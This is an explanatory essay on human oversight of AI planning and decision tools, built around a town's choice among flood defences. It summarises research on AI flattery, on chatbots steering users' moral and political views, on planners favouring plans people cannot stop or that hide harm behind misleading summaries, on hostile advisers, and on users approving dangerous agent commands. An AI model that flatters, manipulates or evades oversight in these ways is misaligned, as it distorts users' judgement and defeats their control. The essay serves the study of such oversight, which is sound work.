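1. Make about 200 pairs of plans using the town's own criteria. In half of them, each plan should be better on something. In the rest, one plan should be at least as good on everything and better on something, or the two should be identical. Without this second half, a system that always refused to choose would get a perfect score.
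2. Work out the right answer to each pair with the score-difference test, using only the values that the town intends to give the system.
3. Ask about every pair twice, with the plans in reverse order the second time. First state the rule: name a winner only if the stated values settle it, and don't add weights, priorities or a majority vote. Any winner on an open pair is then a failure.
4. Repeat the questions without the rule, just asking which plan is better, because that is how busy councillors will ask. Here a winner passes if the answer states the assumption that produced it.
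5. Describe some of the plans in ordinary reports instead of a table, and ask for the score on each criterion as well as the verdict. This separates misreading from bad choosing.
6. If the system ranks or recommends, find its prices. Offer two plans that differ only in cost and homes protected, and raise the cost of the more protective one until the system switches. If it gives up on 100 extra homes when they cost more than 20m, it values a home at 200,000.
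7. Repeat the price test with changes that shouldn't matter, such as the language or whether a councillor or a clerk is asking. Then make changes that might matter, such as describing the homes as rented, and see whether the council would defend the difference.
8. Offer an improvement that costs nothing, and check that the system takes it.

If a system handles 100 open pairs without a failure, its true failure rate on pairs like those is probably below 3%. With only 20 pairs, it could be as high as 14%. The result applies only to the version the town tested, so the contract should require the vendor to announce updates and let the town repeat the audit.

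A failure in step 4 is fairly easy to work around if the system passes step 3, since the vendor can build the rule into every request. Failures in step 7 are more serious. If the system values a home at 200,000 in one language and 50,000 in another, the town can't correct that by adjusting a weight. The town should use the system for forecasts and do the ranking in ordinary software.

### Plans nobody can read in full

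The audit works for plans short enough to fit in a row of a table. A detailed plan for relocating 1,000 households might have 2,000 steps, including land purchases, contracts and changes to local law, so the council would decide from a summary. Yudkowsky argued that what makes a summary useful depends on what people care about. Armstrong went further in *Tools versus agents*, arguing that the standard for a good summary plays the same role as an agent's value function.

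He argues that somebody has to give the system such a standard, and a powerful search will exploit any flaw in it. Suppose a summary counts as good if people in the future would agree that it was. Depending on how the program defines agreement, its top plan might be to kill everyone, with the summary "cure all humans", or to turn the system into an agent that rewires people's minds until they approve of what it told them. If the designers instead try to define a good summary objectively, anything they leave out, such as human autonomy, can disappear from the plans.

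People can't set the standard for a good summary by picking the best of several samples, because they don't know what the underlying plans would do. They could train the system on small problems with known answers, but good summaries of small plans don't guarantee good summaries of enormous ones. Armstrong thought spot checks would help a little.

Arithmetic supports that modest estimate. If 20 of the 2,000 steps contain something the council would object to, checking 100 at random has about a 64% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one step does, the chance is 5%.

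Armstrong also described how a search could favour plans because people will accept them. An agent could carry out a plan that begins by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then the next person, but people following a tool's advice would stop after a victim or two, so the plan would achieve little. A planner that takes this into account will prefer plans that people can't stop, or won't want to stop until it is too late. A much milder version could affect the town if the planner gets credit only for finished projects. It would then favour a wall with a ruinous cancellation fee over a marsh that the council could abandon halfway.

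One of two objections that readers raised to Armstrong's post was that it assumes an opaque planner. An engineer can't interpret every number in a spam filter, but knows why the method works and what to adjust. Another reader answered that most methods in use at the time were already harder to understand than spam filters. The objection has become weaker since 2012, because large neural networks are far more opaque. It still applies to a flood model whose workings engineers can examine.

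The other objection was that a tool doesn't try to get its plans accepted, but only reports which ones score highest on P, the measure it was given. Whether that is true depends on what P measures. Suppose one plan would do 100 units of good if the town carried it out, but has a 10% chance of approval. A second plan would do 40 units and has a 90% chance. A planner that scores each plan as if it will be carried out ranks the first higher, by 100 to 40. A planner that scores the expected effect of showing each plan ranks the second higher, by 36 to 10, and it could raise that score further by making the plan sound better than it is.

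The first kind of planner, like Karnofsky's program, gains nothing by persuading its readers, so Armstrong's argument is much weaker against it than against the second kind, which predicts their reactions. One commenter pointed out that the second kind has the advantage of leaving out plans nobody would ever accept, but the town can remove those itself.

The way a company builds and sells its product can also reintroduce a bias towards plans that users are likely to accept. Training on users' ratings can favour pleasing plans as well as pleasing reports, and so can judging each version by how often clients adopt its recommendations. Buyers should ask whether the company does either.

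Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, imagine a chess player who receives advice from a much stronger program without knowing whether it wants the player to win or lose. A hostile adviser would suggest moves that look good but prove bad a few turns later. A friendly adviser might also have to suggest moves that look good, because the best move can look so strange that the player would ignore it. The player therefore can't tell the two apart by how sensible the advice seems.

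Miller and colleagues propose building both friendly and hostile advisers and finding out when players do better by ignoring all advice. If players should ignore advice whenever the chance of a friendly adviser is below 40%, that would be worse news than a cut-off of 20%. They also suggest letting one adviser of each kind argue in front of the player. A chess game ends within hours and its result helps to show whether the advice was good, whereas the town may wait decades for the storm that tests its wall.

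A council that can't inspect a plan can still require it to be carried out in stages, each with its own forecast and a statement of what would be lost by stopping there. It can have a separate system write the summary, so that the planner doesn't describe its own work. It can also ask for the best plan that its engineers could read in full. If that plan protects 940 homes and the original protects 960, the council can decide whether protecting 20 more homes justifies trusting a plan its engineers can't fully read.

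## How people decide with such a system

A tool-style system gives the council forecasts and plans, then leaves the choice to the council. Whether that choice is really the council's own depends on how people behave when they have such help. Chang points out in *Human in the Loop!* that a judge or employer who receives a machine's output can treat it as settling the matter, ignore it, or do something in between. A council that always adopted the first plan on the list wouldn't be using its right to decide. The information might also change what councillors care about, and they would find that much harder to notice.

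### Patient decision aids

The best evidence that people can use this kind of help well comes from medicine. A patient decision aid describes a choice, such as whether to have a knee replaced, gives evidence about the benefits and harms of each option, and helps patients work out which of those matter most to them. It normally doesn't recommend an option, so it is close to a paper version of a tool-style system.

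*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a review by Dawn Stacey and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants and 71 decisions. In the 21 trials that measured it, people who used an aid were 1.75 times as likely as people with usual care to make a choice that matched their informed values. If 30 patients in 100 would make such a choice with usual care, about 53 would with an aid, with a plausible range of 43 to 64.

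The reviewers had moderate certainty in this evidence. They had high certainty that aids improve knowledge, by about 12 points out of 100, and make people nearly twice as likely to judge the risks accurately. Patients also felt clearer about their values and were 28% less likely to leave the decision to the clinician. Using the aid during a consultation added only a minute and a half.

The aids made no difference to how much people regretted their decisions. That is a little surprising if their choices fitted their values better, though regret may depend more on how a treatment turns out. The match between choices and values is also hard to measure, because if an aid changes a patient's values and researchers ask about them only afterwards, the choice will still appear to match.

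Even so, this result supports leaving value judgements to users. It applies best to systems that resemble the aids, which people write in advance and can check for balance. It applies less well to a chatbot, which writes a new answer for each user and can adapt it to what that user seems to want.

### Risk scores in the courtroom

In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges risk scores for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, hoping to keep low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. Judges still decided the sentences. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studies what happened.

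One study compared offenders whose risk scores fell just on either side of a cutoff. Those just below it, for whom the guidelines recommended an alternative to prison or jail, were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The two groups were almost equally risky, so the recommendation itself must have influenced judges. Still, judges gave an alternative to fewer than half of the people for whom one was recommended.

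Overall, the scores didn't reduce the number of nonviolent offenders behind bars, and there was no robust evidence that they reduced reoffending. One reason was that judges went easier on young defendants. Young people reoffend more, so they get high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. The chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it would have risen by 15 if judges had followed the scores completely.

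In the 2024 journal version, Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the judges had objectives besides reducing reoffending. If so, the arrangement worked as intended, because the judges weighed the predicted risk of reoffending against something the score left out. Someone who cares only about reoffending would still say they failed to use the tool. Racial disparities also grew in the courts that responded most to the scores, partly because judges exercising this discretion gave Black defendants harsher sentences than white defendants with the same score.

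Judges may also have used the scores to protect themselves from blame. For sex offenders, the new guidelines' only change was to allow longer sentences for people with high scores, yet sentences fell on average. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they face larger consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for detaining someone who wouldn't have reoffended. A low score may have made leniency easier to defend. A councillor could likewise cite a flood forecast to avoid answering for a choice that the forecast didn't determine.

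People also pay more attention to some forecasts than to others. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* and found that caseworkers paid attention to extreme scores but disregarded those in the middle of the range.

### When a forecast changes the weights

The Virginia study can't show whether a score changed what judges believed about a defendant or how much they cared about risk. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) reports an experiment designed to separate these two effects.

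Green and Chen gave 2,140 members of the public short profiles of either criminal defendants awaiting trial or people applying for a government home improvement loan. Some participants also saw a computer's estimate of the risk that the defendant would reoffend or miss the trial, or that the applicant would default. The computer didn't recommend a decision. In both the group that saw this estimate and the group that didn't, some participants estimated the risk themselves and others decided whether to detain the defendant or reject the loan. Green and Chen didn't ask anyone to do both, because asking for an estimate would have drawn attention to risk. They used the participants' average estimates to work out how risky each case probably seemed to those making the decisions.

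In the loans experiment, the computer's estimates made people think the applicants were much safer, but people didn't approve more loans:

| | Without the computer's estimate | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Average perceived risk of default | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Applications rejected | 22.1% | 23.1% |
| Chance of rejecting someone with a perceived risk of 30% | 8.7% | 18.8% |

In a simulation where only people's beliefs changed, rejections fell to 14.9%. When their response to risk changed too, rejections were 23.2%. The computer's estimates had made people more cautious about any given level of risk, and this cancelled out the benefit of better predictions.

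The threshold formula from the flood warnings makes the size of the change easier to judge. According to Green and Chen's fitted model, participants without the computer's estimate were as likely to reject as to approve an applicant when the risk of default was about 69%. With the estimate, that point fell to about 52%. If people reject an applicant when the expected harm of lending exceeds the expected harm of refusing, then participants without the estimate treated turning away a good borrower as 2.2 times as bad as lending to someone who defaults, while those with the estimate treated it as only 1.1 times as bad.

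In the detention experiment, people became more sensitive to differences in risk. They were less likely than before to detain someone they thought had a 30% risk, and more likely to detain someone they thought had a 60% risk. This change widened the gap between the detention rates of Black and white defendants by 1.9 percentage points. Participants didn't seem to notice any of this. Those who saw the computer's estimates expressed less support for basing decisions on risk.

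This matters because the arrangement depends on the system improving people's beliefs without changing their values. Jeffrey thought experts could stay out of value judgements by reporting probabilities, but here the computer reported only a probability and the weights still changed. An honest, accurate flood forecast could lead a town to care more about floods, relative to its marsh, simply by drawing attention to flooding.

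These experiments are limited evidence, because the participants weren't officials and their decisions didn't send anyone to jail. Some of the apparent change in values may also be an illusion. The people who estimated risks could earn a bonus for accuracy, but the people who made decisions couldn't, so the second group may have paid less attention to the computer and gone on thinking of the loan applicants as risky. This explanation fits the detention experiment less well, because people there did change their decisions.

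The town can reduce the danger by writing down how much it would pay to protect one home, both before and after it sees the forecasts. A forecast of how many homes a wall would protect is no reason to change the value of one home, so if the figure has doubled, the councillors should ask what else they learned. The display should also give wetland and evictions as much prominence as flooding, even if the system provides less information about them.

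### Chatbots that set out to persuade

Unlike a risk score, a chatbot can argue for a position. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. They told the models to persuade each person on one of 707 political issues, and measured the person's opinion on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

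Talking to a model moved people's views 41 to 52% further than reading a persuasive message the same model had written. A month later, 36 to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point. Models told to offer information and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

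That is awkward for a tool-style system, whose job is to supply facts. People should change their minds when they learn something relevant, so a shift in opinion isn't a fault in itself. But a system that lists eight true facts in favour of the sea wall and two against it could have the same effect as an advocate without recommending either plan. A council should check which facts the system left out as well as whether those it included are true.

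Political opinions mix beliefs with values, so Hackenburg and colleagues' results don't show how much the values moved. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) tested values more directly. In this study, 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgement and four with a neutral one. The first chatbot made them stricter or more lenient, as instructed, and the neutral one had no effect. People didn't realise the first chatbot was trying to persuade them, and they found the two equally convincing. The effect was larger after two weeks, whereas most of the effect in the political study had faded after a month. The sample was small, so larger studies need to test whether such changes grow over time.

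*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) also reports that models with a built-in moral stance shifted users' moral inclinations, and the shift persisted. In all three papers, though, someone had given the chatbot a position to promote. The council's system should have no such instructions.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) is closer to the council's situation. The researchers asked 200 adults to write advice about a dilemma three times and answer a questionnaire about their values each time. Before the second piece of advice, some participants talked the dilemma over with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers introduced as a "thinking partner". The others read a fixed AI-written response. The conversations temporarily shifted people's priorities towards values with a personal focus. Even a temporary shift could matter if councillors talk to a chatbot an hour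 before they vote.

### Flattery

A chatbot can also influence people by agreeing with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of a set of Reddit disputes in which the site's users had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

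In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either flattered them or didn't. Those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship in other ways. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In related experiments with imaginary conflicts, the effect was about the same whether people thought the advice came from a human or an AI. The effect was stronger when they saw the adviser as objective, as many councillors would see a planning system.

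One cause may be that flattering answers leave out the other people involved. In a 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues report that the flattering model was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. If a councillor tells a system that relocation is obviously right and asks for help with a speech, its answer may not mention the tenants.

Flattery could also make the council's own debates seem less worthwhile. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares AI that affirms people's views with AI that stays neutral or challenges them, and reports that the affirming AI made interacting with other people feel harder and less satisfying. That would matter because disagreement from colleagues is one of the main ways councillors find out how a plan would affect other people.

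### How often users hand over the judgement

Experiments show how chatbots can affect people, but not how often they do. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values.

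In one example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. The AI might convince them that the forest is only scrubland, which would distort their beliefs. It might pressure them into thinking that economic needs should outweigh the environment, which would distort their value judgement. Or it might draft a public comment that doesn't express their real position, and they might send it anyway.

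Since nobody can read a person's true values from a transcript, Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for distortion. For value judgements, this means how far the user left questions of right and wrong to the AI. Another Claude model rated the conversations, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. The rates come from a summary by Anthropic, Claude's developer:

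| Level | What the user does | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Sometimes asks for the AI's opinion on values, but keeps the final say | 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | Regularly uses the AI to judge right and wrong | 1 in 210 |
| Severe | Systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |

Conversations at the severe level are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 of them. Problems were most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. About 3% of conversations about law and government had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion.

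Users actively sought these judgements, asking questions like "am I wrong" and "what should I do", and rarely objected to the firm answers they got. In the moderate and severe cases, the AI most often judged someone's character or told the user what to do. Users gave these conversations a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were below average when a conversation contained signs that someone's value judgement or actions had actually been led astray, partly because those signs often included regret.

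Handing over a judgement isn't always a mistake. People defer to doctors and lawyers, and Sharma and colleagues accept that deference can be harmless. They found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgement in the main sample, but this is weak reassurance because their method could detect one only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. The study also covers only one company's product, and that company's own researchers and model did the assessment. It is better evidence of how often people ask an AI to judge for them than of how often the AI's answer changes the judgement they would have reached alone.

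The most useful finding for designers is that users themselves ask for verdicts. Anthropic says that flattery has declined from one generation of its models to the next, but that reducing it further won't be enough because of these requests. A system that leaves value judgements to its users has to do so even when they would rather it made the judgements for them.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

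One remedy, called "cognitive forcing", is to make people think before they see what the machine suggests. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing this with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's, some had to wait for its suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked.

With these designs, people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions than when it simply gave a suggestion with an explanation, though they still accepted some. The benefits were greater for people who enjoy thinking hard. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that chooses designs by customer satisfaction would probably drop the best ones.

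The researchers could count mistakes in the ingredient task because it had right answers. The town has no such answers for its value judgements, but it can check whether they change after people read the system's report. Suppose nine councillors each privately rank the sea wall and the marsh, and say how strongly they prefer their first choice, both before and after reading the report. If the report gave no reason to favour either plan, and each councillor were equally likely to move towards either one, the chance of at least eight moving in the same direction would be only about 4%.

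Such a shift might be reasonable, for example if the councillors learned from the report that the marsh would take 20 years to grow. They should be able to name the fact that changed their minds. If they can't, they should look at how the report presents the plans. The exercise takes perhaps half an hour of a meeting. Its main drawback is that people can become attached to a view once they have written it down, so the first ranking should stay private.

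### Evidence for and against each option

Another remedy is to leave out the recommendation, as the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). When a system recommends an option and explains why, the explanation covers only that option, and the user can do little but accept or reject it. In Miller's alternative, "evaluative AI", the user decides which options to consider, and the system gives evidence for and against each.

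Le, Miller and colleagues tested a version of this in *Towards the New XAI* (2024). People who used it made more accurate decisions than people who received a recommendation, and relied less on the AI when it was wrong. They were also slightly more likely to ignore the AI when it was right, which is a real drawback in a task with correct answers. This matters less for value judgements, where the system has no correct answer to offer, but it could still lead people to dismiss good forecasts.

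For the flood plans, an evaluative report could fit in one table. The last column uses only cost and homes, leaving out the wetland and the households that must move:

| Plan | For | Against | Comes first if protecting a home is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, sea wall | Protects 300 more homes than the marsh; nobody has to move | Destroys 40 ha of wetland | 100,000 to 400,000 |
| B, restored marsh | Cheapest; no wetland lost | Protects the fewest homes except for D; 35 households must move | Under 100,000 |
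| C, relocation | Protects the most homes; no wetland lost | Most expensive; 1,000 households must move | Over 400,000 |
| D, small wall | Nobody has to move; cheaper than A | Protects the fewest homes; destroys 25 ha of wetland | Never on these two criteria |

A councillor can see what they would have to believe to choose each plan. If they also value the wetland at 200,000 a hectare, the sea wall ranks first when they value each home at between about 127,000 and 320,000. The system should therefore let them add a value for the wetland and see how each plan's range changes.

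Reading the case for every plan takes longer than reading one recommendation, and users who want an answer may find it frustrating. The medical trials suggest that the extra time can be modest, since decision aids do much the same thing and added only a minute and a half to consultations. The town would need more time than that, but it is choosing something that may last for decades. Its main difficulty will be making sure that the two columns of evidence are fair. Facts made the chatbots in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments persuasive, and an unbalanced table of facts would still favour one plan. The council could ask a supporter of each plan to check that plan's row before the meeting.

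Chang doubts that governments can keep technology in this modest role, because algorithms already decide what news people read and whether they qualify for a mortgage. Chang would rather design machines that can recognise a hard choice, one where the options are on a par. A machine that is merely uncertain may flip a coin, but Chang thinks that parity between the options never by itself makes a coin flip the right way to choose. An evaluative system could also point out hard choices.

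### When nobody has faced the options before

All these remedies depend on people judging well enough once they have good information and time to think. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, questions whether they do. Dai starts from the fact that a machine learning system that works well on examples like its training data can fail badly on unfamiliar ones, and that someone who searches for inputs that fool it can usually find them.

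Dai thinks human values may have the same weakness. People's moral judgement developed in a narrow range of situations and may be unreliable outside them. Advanced AI could take people outside that range very quickly by giving them new powers and new kinds of choices. An AI that sincerely tries to find what people like best could, in effect, search for options that fool their judgement. It could also produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely convincing. If so, a system that leaves value judgements to its users still relies on unreliable judgement.

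A search could cause this even if nobody intends it. Suppose a planner produces 1,000 familiar plans and ten very unfamiliar ones, all equally good. Councillors score each plan out of 100, and their errors have a standard deviation of 2 points for familiar plans and 10 points for unfamiliar ones. The highest score among the familiar plans will be about 6 points too high, and the highest among the unfamiliar ones about 15 points too high. An unfamiliar plan will come first about 95% of the time, although only 1% of the plans are unfamiliar.

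This is the same effect that makes the top forecast in a long search too optimistic, but here the error is in the judgement of value, so a separate forecasting model can't correct it. The council can reduce the error by asking for fewer plans or by re-examining any strange plan that scores very high.

People have dealt with new situations before, as American law did with aircraft, but the law had decades to adapt, and the aeroplane's inventors weren't searching for whatever lawmakers would approve most easily. If people form their values when they face a choice, a judgement about a new option can't be a mistaken report of an old judgement, so there may be no such thing as an error here. Someone who holds this view can still prefer the judgements that people would stand by after living with them and hearing the arguments against them, because people sometimes disown judgements they made in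 haste or under pressure.

The problem is more serious for some decisions than for others. People have built walls and moved villages for centuries, so the town can learn from what happened elsewhere. Dai's argument is much stronger for choices such as redesigning human desires or creating new kinds of minds, which have no earlier examples to learn from.

### Slower steps, reversible choices and help with thinking

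One reply is to move more slowly. If people face a new kind of choice in small steps, each step is close to something they have already experienced, and they can correct their judgement along the way. But delay can also do harm, since the next storm could hit before the council has finished deliberating. Moving slowly also requires everyone who could rush ahead to hold back, which is easier for one town than for competing companies or countries.

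People need less agreement to make a choice they can reverse. Suppose the town could relocate 100 households for 12m before deciding about the other 900, and working in two stages added 6m to the total. If the pilot convinced the council that relocation was a mistake, the council would save the remaining 108m. The pilot is therefore worth its extra cost if the chance of that happening is more than 6/108, or about 6%, before counting the risk of a flood during the delay. A council that has never moved a neighbourhood should probably put the chance higher than that.

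A pilot tests people's values only if they can still recognise a bad result afterwards. The first households to move might be volunteers who like change, or they might get used to their new street. A choice that changes the people who will judge it is hard to reverse in practice, even if the money and land are still available. Before the pilot, the council could write down what would count as a reason to stop.

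In *Three AI Safety Related Ideas* (2018), Dai suggested that AI might support moral and philosophical reflection as well as threaten it. A system could give a councillor the best case against their view, describe daily life under each plan, or point out that two of their principles conflict. The experiments on persuasion apply here too, because a system that helps someone reflect has many chances to steer them.

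Help of this kind can also replace the thinking it is meant to support. Commenting on a post by the research organisation Forethought, someone with experience of scenario planning warned that the main value of such exercises often comes from getting the right people into a room to think about the future. If software did the exercise for them, decision-makers might lose the skill, feel less connected to future generations and consider fewer options, because "The computer has handled it, these are the 4 options". Another participant replied that good tools should let people do more scenario planning themselves. The commenter agreed but wondered whether busy organisations would use the time they saved for something else.

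Before using the system, the town could hold a meeting where councillors and residents write down what kind of town they would want after the next major storm and what they would be ashamed to have given up to get it. The system could then look for gaps and contradictions in what they wrote.

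## When there are too many judgements, or many people to judge

Once the council has chosen a plan, carrying it out takes thousands of smaller choices, such as which contractor to hire and which trees to fell. If the system drafts 200 of these decisions a day and an official spends three minutes on each, judging them all takes ten hours. An official with one hour to spare can spend three minutes on each of 20 decisions, or 18 seconds on each of the 200.

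The arrangement described so far works best for one attentive user. It works less well when the user has too little time to think about each judgement, or when a decision belongs to many people who want different things.

### Why systems that wait may lose

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern claims that agents will beat tools in the market and, separately, that acting makes a system more intelligent.

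The economic claim starts from the fact that when one step of a process gets faster, the other steps still limit the overall speed. If a person's checks take up half the time in a trading system, even infinitely fast software would only double its speed. The person may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, in Gwern's account, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick. Gwern also thinks customers want results more than advice, since a driver would rather arrive than get good directions.

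How much this matters depends on how much of the total time is spent waiting for people. If the sea wall takes ten years to build and the council spends three months choosing it, the wall would be finished about 2% sooner without the council. For the 200 daily decisions, nearly all the time may be spent waiting for the official. The economic claim is therefore strong for small, frequent choices and weak for the choice between the four plans.

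Gwern claims that a program learns faster if it can choose what to study. Suppose engineers want to know, to the nearest centimetre, the water level between 0 and 10 metres at which a wall starts to leak. Testing every centimetre would take about 1,000 simulated storms. A program that picks each test after seeing the last result can halve the range every time and finish in ten tests. Gwern's own examples include the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which first learned to predict human moves and then became superhuman by playing against itself.

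But practice games and simulated storms happen inside a computer, and a program trained this way can still give its findings to a person. The claim supports letting a system act while it learns, not letting it sign the town's contracts.

The argument is stronger when only real actions produce the data. Gwern cites YouTube, which moved from predicting the next video to using a program that accounted for how its recommendations affected users later. The lead researcher called this YouTube's largest launch improvement in two years and said it could "lead the users toward a different state". It was an improvement by YouTube's own measure of success, but the users may not have been better off.

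Gwern adds that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can choose to only talk. That holds only if the agent has the right goal, and people in the town disagree about what the goal should be.

### What has happened since

In *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, West (2023) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum how the old predictions had turned out. Karnofsky had expected tools to be the default form of advanced AI. One reader, JP Addison, thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because chatbots were far more general than the tool camp had predicted but "extremely non-agentic". Daniel Kokotajlo replied that developers were heading for agents unless they coordinated to avoid it, and promised to admit a serious error if, five years later, the leading systems were still basically autocomplete and nobody had held agents back.

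In 2026, Anthropic reported that the share of projects with signs of coding agents on GitHub, a code-sharing site, had more than doubled since late 2025. Users of Anthropic's own agent, Claude Code, spent an average of 20 hours a week with it.

Other fields moved more slowly, as the title of The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* suggests. The report covered a study from early 2026, but by the autumn Google Maps was booking appointments. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that an automated check would replace most requests for approval in new Claude Code sessions. An October update extended this to most Claude apps on several plans.

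The economic claim has held up well in programming and looks increasingly right elsewhere. Anthropic also reports that, at businesses that adopted the automated check, the people who use it complete about 25% more code changes. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the most enthusiastic programmers may have adopted it first.

### What approval is worth

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Most requests are probably harmless and deserve approval, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. A better test is whether they notice a bad request.

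In a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, Anthropic replaced one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automated check blocked the same commands 89% of the time. Anthropic was about to make that check its default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less at stake, and real users might do better. But low stakes don't easily explain why the testers got worse as the session went on.

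| What changes with experience | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands refused, within one session | About 17% | About 5%, after 50 or more requests |
| Sessions in which users approve everything automatically | About 20% | Over 40%, after about 750 sessions |
| Steps at which users interrupt the agent | About 5% | About 9% |

The last two rows come from The Decoder. Anthropic interprets them as a change of strategy, in which experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That can be sensible for code, which programmers can usually restore, but it would be a bad way to supervise work that can't be undone, such as felling trees.

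Programmers describe the same habits. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 programmers about permission requests. Of these, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. One person they interviewed complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports, 80 of which involved users who had let the agent act without asking. In 31 reports, including some of those 80, users couldn't properly judge the requests because the screen showed a command but not what it would do to their files.

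Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference. Suppose the town's system stops asking an official about tree-fellings after the official approves 50 in a row. The official may have kept approving them only because of tiredness. Inferring values from behaviour has long been difficult, and the same difficulty applies when the behaviour is pressing an approval button.

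### Asking less often

People look harder at some requests than others. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Plans may just contain more to dislike, but approving one plan takes less time than approving its 200 steps. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that some products already ask users to approve whole plans. Once a user approves one, the system fills in every detail that the plan leaves open.

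Another remedy is for users to write standing rules. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the task required, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved every action separately. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

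People who wrote rules saw fewer requests, 10.9 on average instead of 18, but they didn't reliably save time overall. They blocked only about 40% of the unnecessary actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided on each action separately. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the judging. When the requests came, they approved two-thirds of the unnecessary actions.

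Not all of those approvals were mistakes. Everyone in the rule-writing group who was asked agreed to let the agent phone the airport and confirm the flight, and they may well have wanted the call. Yan also recruited part of that group later than the others. The study supports the claim that people avoid committing themselves in advance more strongly than the claim that rules make them careless.

Rules also leave judgements to the designer and the system. Yan chose the four kinds of action, and five of the 18 actions fit none of them and ran automatically. In a separate test, a language model sorted software tools by kind, and a "never" rule based on its answers would have missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked. If the town forbids its agent to damage wetland, the agent still has to decide whether a muddy ditch counts as wetland.

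If the town instead asked to see only decisions worth more than, say, 10,000, it could miss 190 a day just under that limit, which would add up to almost 1.9m. It could also miss the felling of a 200-year-old oak, which might cost only 300. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a better filter that rates each action by how much damage it could do and whether anyone could undo it. The software blocks the most dangerous actions, allows the safest and sends the rest to a person. Anthropic's check similarly looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment.

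Here the value judgement is in the rating. Almost everyone would agree that a command that wipes a database is bad, so a program can learn to catch it. But whether losing an oak is serious damage depends on whom the town asks, and the check's 89% success rate isn't evidence either way.

The official could also review a random sample of decisions after the system has made them. Reviewing 20 a day would take an hour. If the system makes one decision a day that the town would object to, the official has a 10% chance of seeing it that day and about an 88% chance of seeing at least one such decision in 20 working days. By then the system will have made 20 of these decisions, so sampling is good for finding recurring bad decisions that the town can undo.

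| Remedy | What a person still judges | What the system or its designer judges |
|---|---|---|
| Approving whole plans | The outline | Every detail the plan leaves open |
| Standing rules | Kinds of action, in advance | Which kinds exist, and which one each action belongs to |
| Asking above a stake | The large or permanent cases | How to measure the stake, and everything below the limit |
| Reviewing samples | A fraction, afterwards | Everything, before anyone looks |

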